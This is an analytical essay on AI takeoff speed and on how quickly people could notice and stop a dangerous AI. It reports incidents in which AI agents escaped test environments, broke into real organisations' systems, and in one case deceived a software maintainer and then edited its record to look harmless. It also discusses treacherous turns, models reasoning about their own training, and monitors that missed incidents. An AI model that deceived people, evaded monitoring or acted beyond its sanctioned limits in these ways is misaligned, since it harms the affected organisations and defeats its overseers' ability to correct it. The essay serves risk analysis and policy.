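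Forethought thinks that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks, but only at the end of a long process in which each generation of machines builds a better one. It bases this on how fast animals multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and Forethought considers them a better guide than bacteria because they have brains and are capable of fairly complicated behaviour. Rats are stronger and cleverer, and their populations take about six weeks to double.

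An AI could skip that process if it could design the final machines just by thinking. The usual example of replacing experiment with thought is predicting the shapes of proteins. *Contra EY* objects that AlphaFold 2 gave only one stable shape for each protein and couldn't handle groups of proteins. That objection is now dated, because by 2024 AlphaFold 3 was predicting how proteins fit together with each other and with other molecules. But knowing what shape a molecule will take is far from enough to know whether a factory made of such molecules will work.

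The essay's better example is Moderna's COVID vaccine. The company produced its first batch 45 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which shows how quickly design and production can go. But the vaccine uses a kind of RNA that researchers first made in 1984, 36 years before anyone mass-produced a vaccine from it. An AI might have done those 36 years of work much faster, depending on how much of the time researchers spent thinking and how much they spent waiting for experiments.

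Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a computer simulation to study this. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, gave simulated agents a set of 100 possible discoveries, some of which depended on others, and in most versions added ideas that led nowhere. The agents chose ideas to test, one after another, until they had found everything useful. More intelligent agents chose better, but every agent needed the same amount of time to carry out a given test. The chance that an agent picked a useful idea was

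*i + (1 − i) × r*

where *i* is the agent's intelligence on a scale from 0 to 1 and *r* is the share of the available ideas that would work. Luuk set *i* at 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary agent.

If half of the ideas would work, the superintelligence picks a good one 95% of the time and the ordinary agent 55% of the time, so the superintelligence is about 1.7 times as fast. If only one idea in fifty would work, the figures are 90% and 12%, and the superintelligence is 7.6 times as fast. However rare good ideas become, it can never be more than nine times as fast, because its 0.9 is nine times the ordinary agent's 0.1.

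Luuk ran six versions of the simulation, 100 times each for agents at five levels of intelligence. The superintelligence was 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary agent in an easy version with no useless ideas added, and 7.5 times as fast in a harder one where three-quarters of the ideas were useless. Its advantage grew because the ordinary agent went from about 22 steps to almost 100, while the superintelligence only went from 12 to 13.

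So an AI with a large advantage over people could still take a long time to finish. In another version, each test took 100 times as long, to represent physical experiments instead of digital ones. Even an agent that always made the best choice then needed 902 units of time, or about nine tests in a row, compared with 9.4 units in the digital version. To fit nine tests into a week, an AI would have to finish each in less than 19 hours. If each took 14 weeks, as a fast batch of chips does, all nine would take almost two and a half years.

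Luuk also made some steps wait for permission. In the digital version, this cut the superintelligence's advantage over the ordinary agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligence lost more because it had been wasting little time before. An AI that had to order materials from a careful supplier might be delayed in the same way.

These numbers come from how Luuk built the simulation, not from real-world measurements. The limit of nine follows from Luuk's choice of 0.9 and 0.1, and it would have been 900 if the ordinary agent had scored 0.001. The simulated AI needed about nine tests in a row, but a real one might need as few as two or as many as two thousand.

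The simulation also lets intelligence help only by choosing what to test. A clever researcher can also design a quicker test, learn ten things from one result, or run a hundred experiments at once in different laboratories. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and new discoveries built by combining old ones. The simulation does show that if some tests have to follow others, and nobody can make them quicker, more intelligence can't get the total below the time those tests take. People disagree about whether nanotechnology depends on such tests.

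Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. This example is less convincing than it looks, because the physicists were right in 1964. An AI with a correct design for a nanofactory wouldn't have to wait 48 years for confirmation, because it could build the nanofactory and see if it worked. If its designs usually worked the first time, it would need few experiments. But a nanofactory has many parts that all have to work together. If an AI had a 90% chance of getting each of 50 new parts right without testing, it would have about a 0.5% chance of getting all of them right.

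In another online discussion, a sceptic doubted that even a million superintelligences could invent nanotechnology within a year using only what is available on Earth, since building enough laboratories might itself take longer than that. Someone else answered that the same reasoning would have led people in 1600 to call flying machines impossible. The sceptic replied that anyone in 1600 who said flying machines were at least 100 years away would have been right. The comparison with flying machines only supports the claim that nanotechnology will arrive eventually, but a takeover within a week would require it almost immediately.

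However, the experiments could happen before that week. An AI could spend two years designing proteins for a drug company whose staff gladly ran its experiments, and learn most of what it needed before anyone thought it was dangerous.

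## Whether the danger would be recognised in time

An AI that spent two years preparing at a drug company would give people two years to respond only if someone realised at the start what it was doing. People can start responding only once they recognise the danger, so a slow takeoff that they notice late can leave them less time than a fast one that they notice early.

### Suspicion, acceptance and agreement

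A researcher may suspect that an AI is dangerous months before the company that built it accepts this, and governments may take longer still. One reason is that a correct suspicion can look just like a false alarm. *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?*, an article on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a LessWrong member who publicly called for an alarm in 2022, giving a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. After readers objected, the member called the post rash, retracted it and apologised. The forecast may still prove right, since the seven years run until 2029. The article compares the problem to a pandemic, which is easiest to stop at the start. But it then kills fewer people each day than car accidents do, so it is hard to persuade anyone to lock down a city.

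Companies can also be slow to accept a danger, even when they have plenty of evidence and are studying it closely. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began to check its own tests. By the following day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models to find a hidden piece of text in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

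At first, Anthropic thought this was closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It changed its mind on 9 September, six weeks after publishing that view. By then, it had found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and were reckless in pursuing their task. Claude Mythos 5, for example, took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. If a week-long takeoff had begun in July, it would have ended while the company still blamed the set-up.

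Governments often depend on companies to tell them what has happened. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some on US government websites, and the company briefed the White House about these. But officials who can't check a company's account may not know how to interpret it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the July incidents were a stunt to show off the new models' power.

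### Why the warning might be weak or late

An AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such an AI stops pretending. Safety tests might not reveal its goals, because it could behave well in the tests and badly elsewhere.

Even very simple programs can do something similar. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. When Ofria varied the tests to make them harder to recognise, the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some still passed. This happened without any planning by the organisms, because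 Ofria deleted only those that reproduced faster during the test.

An AI that could think about its own training might do this on purpose. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety lab Apollo Research, report that a Chinese model occasionally reasons about how its actions might affect its training and so change later models. For example, it sometimes considers that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future. The researchers noticed this while reading transcripts of ordinary tests and had not tried to cause it. Their best guess is that it grew out of the model's habit of working out what would earn it a reward.

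This is evidence that a model can do one of the things needed to fake good behaviour, but not that GLM-5.3 was faking. In the examples Højmark and Newman found, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. They warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way, and urge any developer who finds such reasoning during training to disclose it.

People might also recognise the danger clearly and still be too late. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes this argument in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), which says that the point of no return may come years before AI visibly controls anything. He gives three examples:

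- A company has a superhuman AI safely contained, but nobody knows how to make such an AI safe to use. Rivals will soon release their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the risk.
- Weaker AIs have spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can win political support for slowing down.
- AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so divided that nobody can get governments to take the risk seriously.

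In the first example, the company's researchers have recognised the danger but lack the time to persuade others. The other two are more debatable, because Kokotajlo considers it too late once the people trying to reduce the risk have lost most of their influence, even if governments could still switch the AI off.

A critic replied that there is no single point of no return, because the timing depends on what people are able to do. Kokotajlo agreed that the date depends on whose influence you are talking about. For example, a company that can shut down only its own data centres will run out of time sooner than a group of governments that can shut down everyone's. The company may therefore gain little from recognising the danger early unless it can quickly convince the governments.

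Others doubt that people will take warnings seriously even when they see them. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that around 2010 people sometimes said the world would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in laboratory tests, and the response was mostly indifference. People always found a reason not to worry: it happened only occasionally, the test was contrived, or the AI might have been playing a role.

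Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "Lemoine effect", named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. People dismiss an alarm that is raised too early. Each later case is only a little worse than the last, so it doesn't seem like news, and people have stopped paying attention by the time an AI escapes.

They also expect that any disaster large enough to shock people would come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, and that people might draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they had to build better AI quickly to defend against the next pandemic.

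### Why an AI might give itself away

The opposing argument is named after Leeroy Jenkins, a character in a well-known video of the online game World of Warcraft. While his team carefully plans an attack, Leeroy charges in alone and gets everyone killed. An overconfident AI could similarly ruin the plans of more careful AIs by attacking too early and alerting people.

A simple simulation shows how an AI might attack too early. A thousand AIs are secretly planning to take over, and each estimates how long it must prepare to have an 80% chance of success. The right answer is ten years. Their estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two, so most are roughly right. But the first attack comes from the most overconfident AI, typically after about four years.

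The result depends heavily on how many AIs make their own estimates. With the same average and standard deviation, the chance of an attack that comes at least four years too early is:

| Number of AIs with independent estimates | Chance that at least one attacks four or more years early |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 1 | 2% |

A thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake, in which case they would count as one AI. But copies don't always behave alike. One of the Claude models in the July incidents stopped its attack when it realised its target was real. When Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points, it usually carried on attacking. So if enough copies of even a single model were running, a few might act rashly.

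Rapid progress is a more serious problem for the argument. In another version of the simulation, developers released new AIs over 50 years, and the preparation time an AI needed fell from 100 years to one. The later AIs were ready to win while the early, overconfident ones were still preparing. An extremely fast takeoff could have the same effect, since a flawed AI would have hardly any time to make its mistake.

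A failed attack would help only if people responded to it. The September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl disaster set back nuclear power although it killed fewer people than many assume. It would be reasonable to expect an AI that deliberately killed people to frighten the public at least as much. Yudkowsky and Soares give COVID as a counterexample. Scientists still don't know whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but even a small chance that it did would seem reason enough to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. In August 2025, such research was still continuing in most of the world.

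They think the United States responded to September 11 so strongly, going on to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to do that. If they are right, the response to a warning shot depends less on how frightening it is than on what people in government were prepared to do beforehand.

Carlsmith is more hopeful that people would correct course after a frightening failure. But that is harder when the damage spreads. Engineers made planes safe partly by learning from crashes, each of which did limited damage. A dangerous virus that escapes from a laboratory becomes harder to contain as it spreads. An AI that can copy itself is more like the virus, so an early failure is useful as a warning only if it happens while people can still contain the damage.

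People also have to understand what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA, which lost three astronauts in the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. Its engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. When Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence, it couldn't identify a single cause. It did find that the habit had become less common in its newer models and that more alignment training reduced it, which is some progress even though the cause is still unknown.

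### How long the 2026 intrusions went unnoticed

The events of 2026 give some idea of how long people take to notice when an AI does something dangerous in the real world. In July, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes this activity as sustained and unsanctioned. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison, dates it to 25–28 July and counts 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges.

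| What the AI did | When it began | When people discovered it | Delay | How they discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems | January | August | 6 to 8 months | Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR |
| Claude models broke into real systems (the earliest case that Anthropic reported in July) | April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks | OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review |
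| Agents in AISI's tests acted against real people and organisations | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days | Staff detected unusual data transfers |

Each of Anthropic's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the attacks were over long before anyone knew about them. Neither of the two targeted organisations that Anthropic could reach by 30 July had noticed anything. If people took 12 weeks to discover an AI that needed only a week to become unstoppable, they would begin to respond 11 weeks too late. If the AI needed three months, they would have about a week to respond.

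People can also notice the harm without recognising the cause. In one of the incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real computers installed and ran it. PyPI's automated security removed the program after about an hour, but Anthropic found out only through the later review that its own model was responsible.

These delays may be a poor guide to how long it would take to notice a truly dangerous AI. It could take longer, because the Claude models in these four incidents made no attempt to hide what they had done, and Anthropic had a complete record of their actions and written reasoning. A hostile AI running on stolen computers would leave its developer no such record. The table also includes only intrusions that someone eventually discovered. But it could also take less time, because almost nobody was looking for this kind of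 behaviour before July, and an AI that was trying to take over the world would probably have to do much more than break into a few companies.

AISI's case is the closest to a hidden attack. A Mythos 5 agent researched the maintainers of a real software project, invented online identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another name, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The institute said it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*.

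This fits the Leeroy Jenkins argument fairly well, because an AI tried to deceive people before it was good enough at deception, and ordinary network monitoring caught it. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* adds that the institute contained the incident about an hour after detecting it. But the agents weren't trying to take over anything, and a more capable one might have kept its data transfers small enough to look normal.

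People also responded unevenly to the warnings in these incidents. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to stop all its cybersecurity tests within two days. Yet AISI's incident began four days after the same disclosure, in a test that deliberately gave agents internet access with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI may have had a chance to act earlier, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates the first signs to weeks before the breach.

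### Using AI to watch AI

One reason for the long delays is that companies have far more evidence than people can read. After discovering the January incident, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Reading those for one minute each would take a person about 77 years of full-time work. Anthropic had Claude read them instead, and it found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

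Those four incidents involved only seven runs. A monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in ten thousand would have produced about 48,000 false alarms across the full set. An AI company may therefore have enough evidence to recognise a danger, and even an alert about it, but not know which alert to believe.

Companies have started to watch their models more closely since July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects when a model tries to escape from a test or unexpectedly gets access to the internet. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI has also added monitoring, including checks on its models' written reasoning, and centralised its response to incidents. If such systems work, the delay could shrink from months to seconds, at least for the behaviour they are designed to catch.

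Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it reported in July. Its new real-time monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another set of monitors, which check a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nobody could be harmed. Mythos 5 wasn't trying to fool the monitor, and a model that tried might succeed more often.

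Tests before release have a similar weakness, because a test designed for one kind of bad behaviour can easily miss another. In January 2026, Anthropic published a study showing that its audits could catch models it had trained to sabotage the company openly. But its audits gave no warning of the behaviour behind the intrusions, because Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real.

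Reading what models write may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If GLM-5.3 had not written down its thoughts about training, Højmark and Newman couldn't have found them by reading transcripts.

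Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on an alternative, translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this method. The team says these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but they might reveal a plan that a model never wrote down.

Even a perfect monitor would alert only the company that ran it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well people oversee the company's AI agents. It also proposes bringing in evaluators from several outside organisations, who would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff and would report incidents. These evaluators could tell the public about a danger while the company was still deciding whether it was real.

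## How quickly people could stop a dangerous AI

Once someone has correctly identified a danger, people still have to confirm it, decide who may act, switch off the model, find any copies, and get other companies and countries to do the same. If the model runs only on its developer's own computers, the developer could probably do its part within a week. If the model has already spread to computers that nobody has a list of, removing it could take years.

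### Confirming the danger and deciding who acts

How long it takes to confirm a danger depends on how much proof people want. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute contained its agents about an hour after noticing a problem, but Anthropic took nearly seven weeks to accept that its models were partly at fault for their intrusions. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' attack on Hugging Face, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

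Governments have less experience of responding to a dangerous AI, so RAND has tried to simulate it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Each session had 11 to 14 participants, who played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

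The participants first learned that a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The story then jumped forward a week, and they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories.

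Their main difficulty was that an attack by China and an attack by a rogue AI required incompatible responses. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China as quickly as possible to lock down networks.

In this scenario, a government with a week to respond would spend the whole week finding out what it was fighting. But the designers wrote that delay into the scenario, so it isn't evidence of how long real investigators would need. A two-hour discussion also isn't evidence of how long real officials would take to decide.

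The exercise is better evidence of what officials would find missing. In every run, participants doubted that the US government could shut down large numbers of connected machines. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first or how to do it safely. One group said the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to organise a response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous robots. Officials would lose time if they had to settle all this during a crisis instead of planning for it beforehand.

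Participants did identify some steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. People could therefore save time by taking reversible steps that do little harm before they confirm the danger. Suspending a model for a day over a false alarm loses a company some revenue and annoys its customers, but if the danger is real, waiting a week for proof may leave it too late to respond. This works less well when false alarms are common, because a company that has repeatedly suspended its model for nothing will probably hesitate to do so again.

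The United States took a much more disruptive step on 11 September 2001. About an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, Ben Sliney, a manager at the aviation authority, ordered every civilian aircraft in the country to land. Nobody had ever given such an order, and it was Sliney's first day in that job. Around 4,500 aircraft were in the air, and US airspace was clear of civilian traffic about two and a half hours later.

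When Ben Sliney ordered all civilian planes over the United States to land on September 11, 2001, he didn't know who the hijackers were or how many planes they had. But pilots were used to obeying air traffic controllers, and nearly all were willing to land. Authority over AI is more divided. A company can stop its own model, the owner of a data centre can cut off the company, and a government might have to persuade or force both. An AI company could still give one employee the power to suspend its models without asking anyone, which would cut the time to decide from days to minutes.

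### Deadlines for telling the government

A government can't respond to a danger it doesn't know about, and several rules now limit how long AI companies can wait before reporting one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives companies 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk management publisher. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, sets deadlines that depend on the harm.

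| Rule | What the company has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
| New York | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| California and New York | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning that its model was involved |
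| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Suppose a company discovers on a Monday that its model has copied itself onto outside computers, and people have one week to stop it. If this counts as a critical safety incident in both New York and California, the company must tell New York by Thursday. Its report under the EU code is due on Saturday. It can wait to tell California until eight days after the week ends, unless it discovers that someone is in imminent danger.

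Under California's SB 53, a company might not have to tell the state that its model had copied itself elsewhere if the model didn't deceive or hurt anyone. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe.

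These rules only govern reporting. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, SB 53 does not require a kill switch. A company could report an incident on time and leave the model running. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for failing to report and up to $3 million for later violations, but IRMI mentions no deadline for officials to act on a report.

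The EU code comes a little closer to requiring a response, because a company's first report must explain what it is doing about the incident and what, if anything, it recommends the authorities do. That could save officials a day or two of working out their options. But all of these deadlines start only when the company notices something, so they don't shorten the weeks or months that an AI's actions might go unnoticed.

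### Switching off one model

Nobody appears to have published how long an AI company would need to switch off one of its main models everywhere. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that models like Claude and ChatGPT run across multiple data centres. But their developers control who can use them, so cutting off the public should take minutes or hours. Stopping a model's work inside the company could take longer, especially if thousands of AI agents are doing jobs that staff rely on.

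Yudkowsky and Soares think people would shut down a dangerous AI too late. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, on their book's website, they argue that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue. By the time a company noticed that its AI had escaped, the AI might be running in a rogue state's data centre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers.

The usual reply is that an AI has to run somewhere, and there are few good places. The largest AI data centres are enormous and use as much electricity as a city. Governments can find them on satellite images, and electricity companies can disconnect them. This is a good reply if the AI is too large to run anywhere else. Even if it controlled all the software in a data centre, people could cut the cables by hand. They would also have to disable the backup batteries and diesel generators, which keep data centres running when the grid fails.

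The reply is much weaker if the AI can run on ordinary computers, or if a government wants to protect it. If the AI needs a large data centre, people might have to check a few hundred buildings. But if Byrnes is right that a human-level AI could run on something like a gaming graphics card, there would be many millions of computers it could hide on.

Escape is only one of the things that can make a system hard to unplug:

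- **Speed.** It becomes powerful faster than people can react.
- **Concealment.** People don't notice how powerful it is, or they know but don't realise that its goals are harmful.
- **Robustness.** Engineers treat any single point of failure as a flaw, so they build important systems to keep working when parts of them break or lose power.
- **Dependence.** Hospitals and businesses need it, and some users may see it as a friend and campaign to keep it on.
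- **Defences.** It can respond to an attempted shutdown with cyberattacks, propaganda or lawyers, or deter people from trying.
- **Replication.** It makes copies faster than people can find them.

Speed and concealment shorten the time available to respond, while the other four problems lengthen the time people need. Developers have commercial reasons to make their systems robust and useful, so some of these problems will probably grow before anyone builds a dangerous AGI. A shutdown that would take a day now might take much longer once banks and power companies rely on the same model.

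### Switching off every copy

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, give some idea of how hard it would be to remove an escaped AI. In May 2017, a worm called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. About seven hours after it began to spread, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that it kept trying to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address to track infections and found that this stopped the worm from spreading.

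Stopping the worm within seven hours was very quick, but it depended on luck. The worm was written to stop if the address responded, and an AI acting to preserve itself would be unlikely to include anything similar. Microsoft had also released a fix for the flaw two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

Removing a computer worm completely can take many years. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, infected millions of computers. Within months, security companies formed an alliance against it and took control of many of the web addresses it used to get instructions. More than ten years later, it was still on several hundred thousand machines. An AGI could be harder to remove, since Conficker couldn't think and nobody was seriously trying to keep it going by then. But most of those machines belonged to people who didn't know or care that they were infected, and people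 would make a much greater effort against an AI that threatened everyone.

If people couldn't find every copy, they might consider more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States could do on its own and at short notice. It assumes that the AI has spread or will soon spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. It leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, so it covers what people might try if those had failed.

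The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. If people needed to cover a tenth of the world's land, the number of explosions would be

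*15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150*

They would also have to leave gaps between the explosions for the atmosphere to recover. Even then, many of the AI's computers might survive. A metal building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large data centres may be particularly well shielded. The attack might damage power grids more than computers, and people would need the grids as much as the AI did. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

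Shutting down the internet would be less violent, and there are several ways to attempt it. One is to attack the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of this system, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. If all twelve stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, once copies of the records on other computers expired. But an AI could store the numerical addresses and use those instead.

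The largest network companies could also withdraw the routes that guide traffic across the internet, which would make nearly all of the internet unreachable. But the US government would need to control almost all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad. An AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

People could also physically disconnect the internet. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks people couldn't disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but the AI could still use satellites and private links.

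Any of these shutdowns would disrupt banks, emergency services and factories. They would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from each infected computer and organise this without the internet.

The remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI. People could release programs that spread everywhere and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, or a "hunter/killer" AI that finds its copies and deletes them. Nobody has built either. A hunter might need as much freedom as the AI it was hunting, and people could then lose control of it too. It would have a big advantage because it could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal. Vermeer considers AI tools the most likely of the options to work, but highly speculative.

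The study is not based on tests or simulations, and Vermeer calls it preliminary. Its weakest point as a guide to response times is its assumption that the United States would act alone because there would be no time to start negotiating with other countries. Countries that had agreed on a plan beforehand could disconnect their own data centres and networks at the same time, which might work better than any option on this list and do much less damage.

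### Getting companies and countries to act together

No one has had to coordinate a worldwide shutdown of an AI, but companies are now responding to another danger that affects everyone. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company had found them separately in recent months and promptly told the US government. The solution is to switch to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to finish switching several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for their most critical systems.

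That is a big acceleration, but the switch could still take almost seven months from the announcement. These are two of the most technically capable companies in the world. They knew about the problem before almost anyone else, and the replacement already existed. Many hospitals and local governments will presumably take much longer.

SiliconANGLE (2026) explains why such changes are slow, based on the experience of the internet company Cloudflare. Companies rely on each other's systems, and some of the digital keys that prove their identity are meant to last for years. Companies also have to turn off the old methods completely, because otherwise an attacker can force a computer to fall back on them. They then have to replace any passwords or keys that might have leaked. People removing an AI would have a similar problem, because a single computer they missed could let it spread again.

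The comparison probably makes people look slower than they would be in an emergency. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, so they have good reason not to rush and break their own systems. Switching a system off is also easier than replacing it while people are using it.

Something that nobody depends on yet is even easier to stop. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos found a way to attack HAWK, a candidate for the new cryptography standards, and the team behind HAWK withdrew it from consideration. Wetmore (2026) argues in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that this shows the evaluation process working as it should. If someone had found the flaw ten years after HAWK became a standard, fixing it could have taken years. Similarly, people could abandon a dangerous AI much more quickly if they discovered the danger before releasing it.

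Countries would find it harder than companies to coordinate, since each might suspect the others of secretly keeping their AI running. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that states agree to halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping access to current, safe uses. The participants in RAND's exercise wanted a more modest step, a channel for discussing rogue AI with China, set up before a crisis began. Either would let governments do some of the slow work of coordinating before they had to respond to a dangerous AI.

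The closest real cases for each step suggest which ones could fit into a week:

| Step | Closest real case | Time it took | Possible within a week? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the danger | Anthropic's review of its models' intrusions | 1 day to find them, and nearly 7 weeks to accept that the models were partly at fault | Yes, if people act before they fully understand the cause |
| Decide who acts | The order to land all US aircraft in 2001 | About 1 hour | Yes, if someone already has the authority |
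| Switch off one model | The AI Security Institute's containment of its agents | About 1 hour | Yes, if it hasn't escaped |
| Stop copies from spreading | WannaCry | About 7 hours | Only with luck or a prepared method |
| Remove every copy | Conficker | Unfinished after 10 years | Very unlikely |
| Coordinate companies | Anthropic's and OpenAI's switch to new cryptography | Up to 7 months | Only if they have a plan ready |
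| Coordinate countries | No close case | Unknown | Unlikely without an existing agreement |

People could take some of these steps at the same time, so the total time might be less than the sum of the steps. But in all the quick cases, one person or organisation could act without anyone else's agreement. If a dangerous AI had spread beyond its developer, people would probably need more than a week to stop it.

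### Whether AI could speed up the response

Most of these times come from people working at human speed, and people might have much better tools by the time a dangerous AGI exists. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this point in a 2025 response to *AI 2027*, arguing that the scenario makes one AI enormously powerful while leaving everyone else's ability to defend themselves about the same. If AI can make decades of scientific progress in a few years, people could use it to build better defences against hacking, biological weapons and manipulation.

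The cryptography case partly supports Buterin. AI helped find the weaknesses, and people learned about them in time to start replacing the vulnerable systems. But the case also shows that finding a weakness quickly helps little if the steps that follow are slow. An AI might find a flaw and write the fix within two hours, but a hospital might still take two months to install it.

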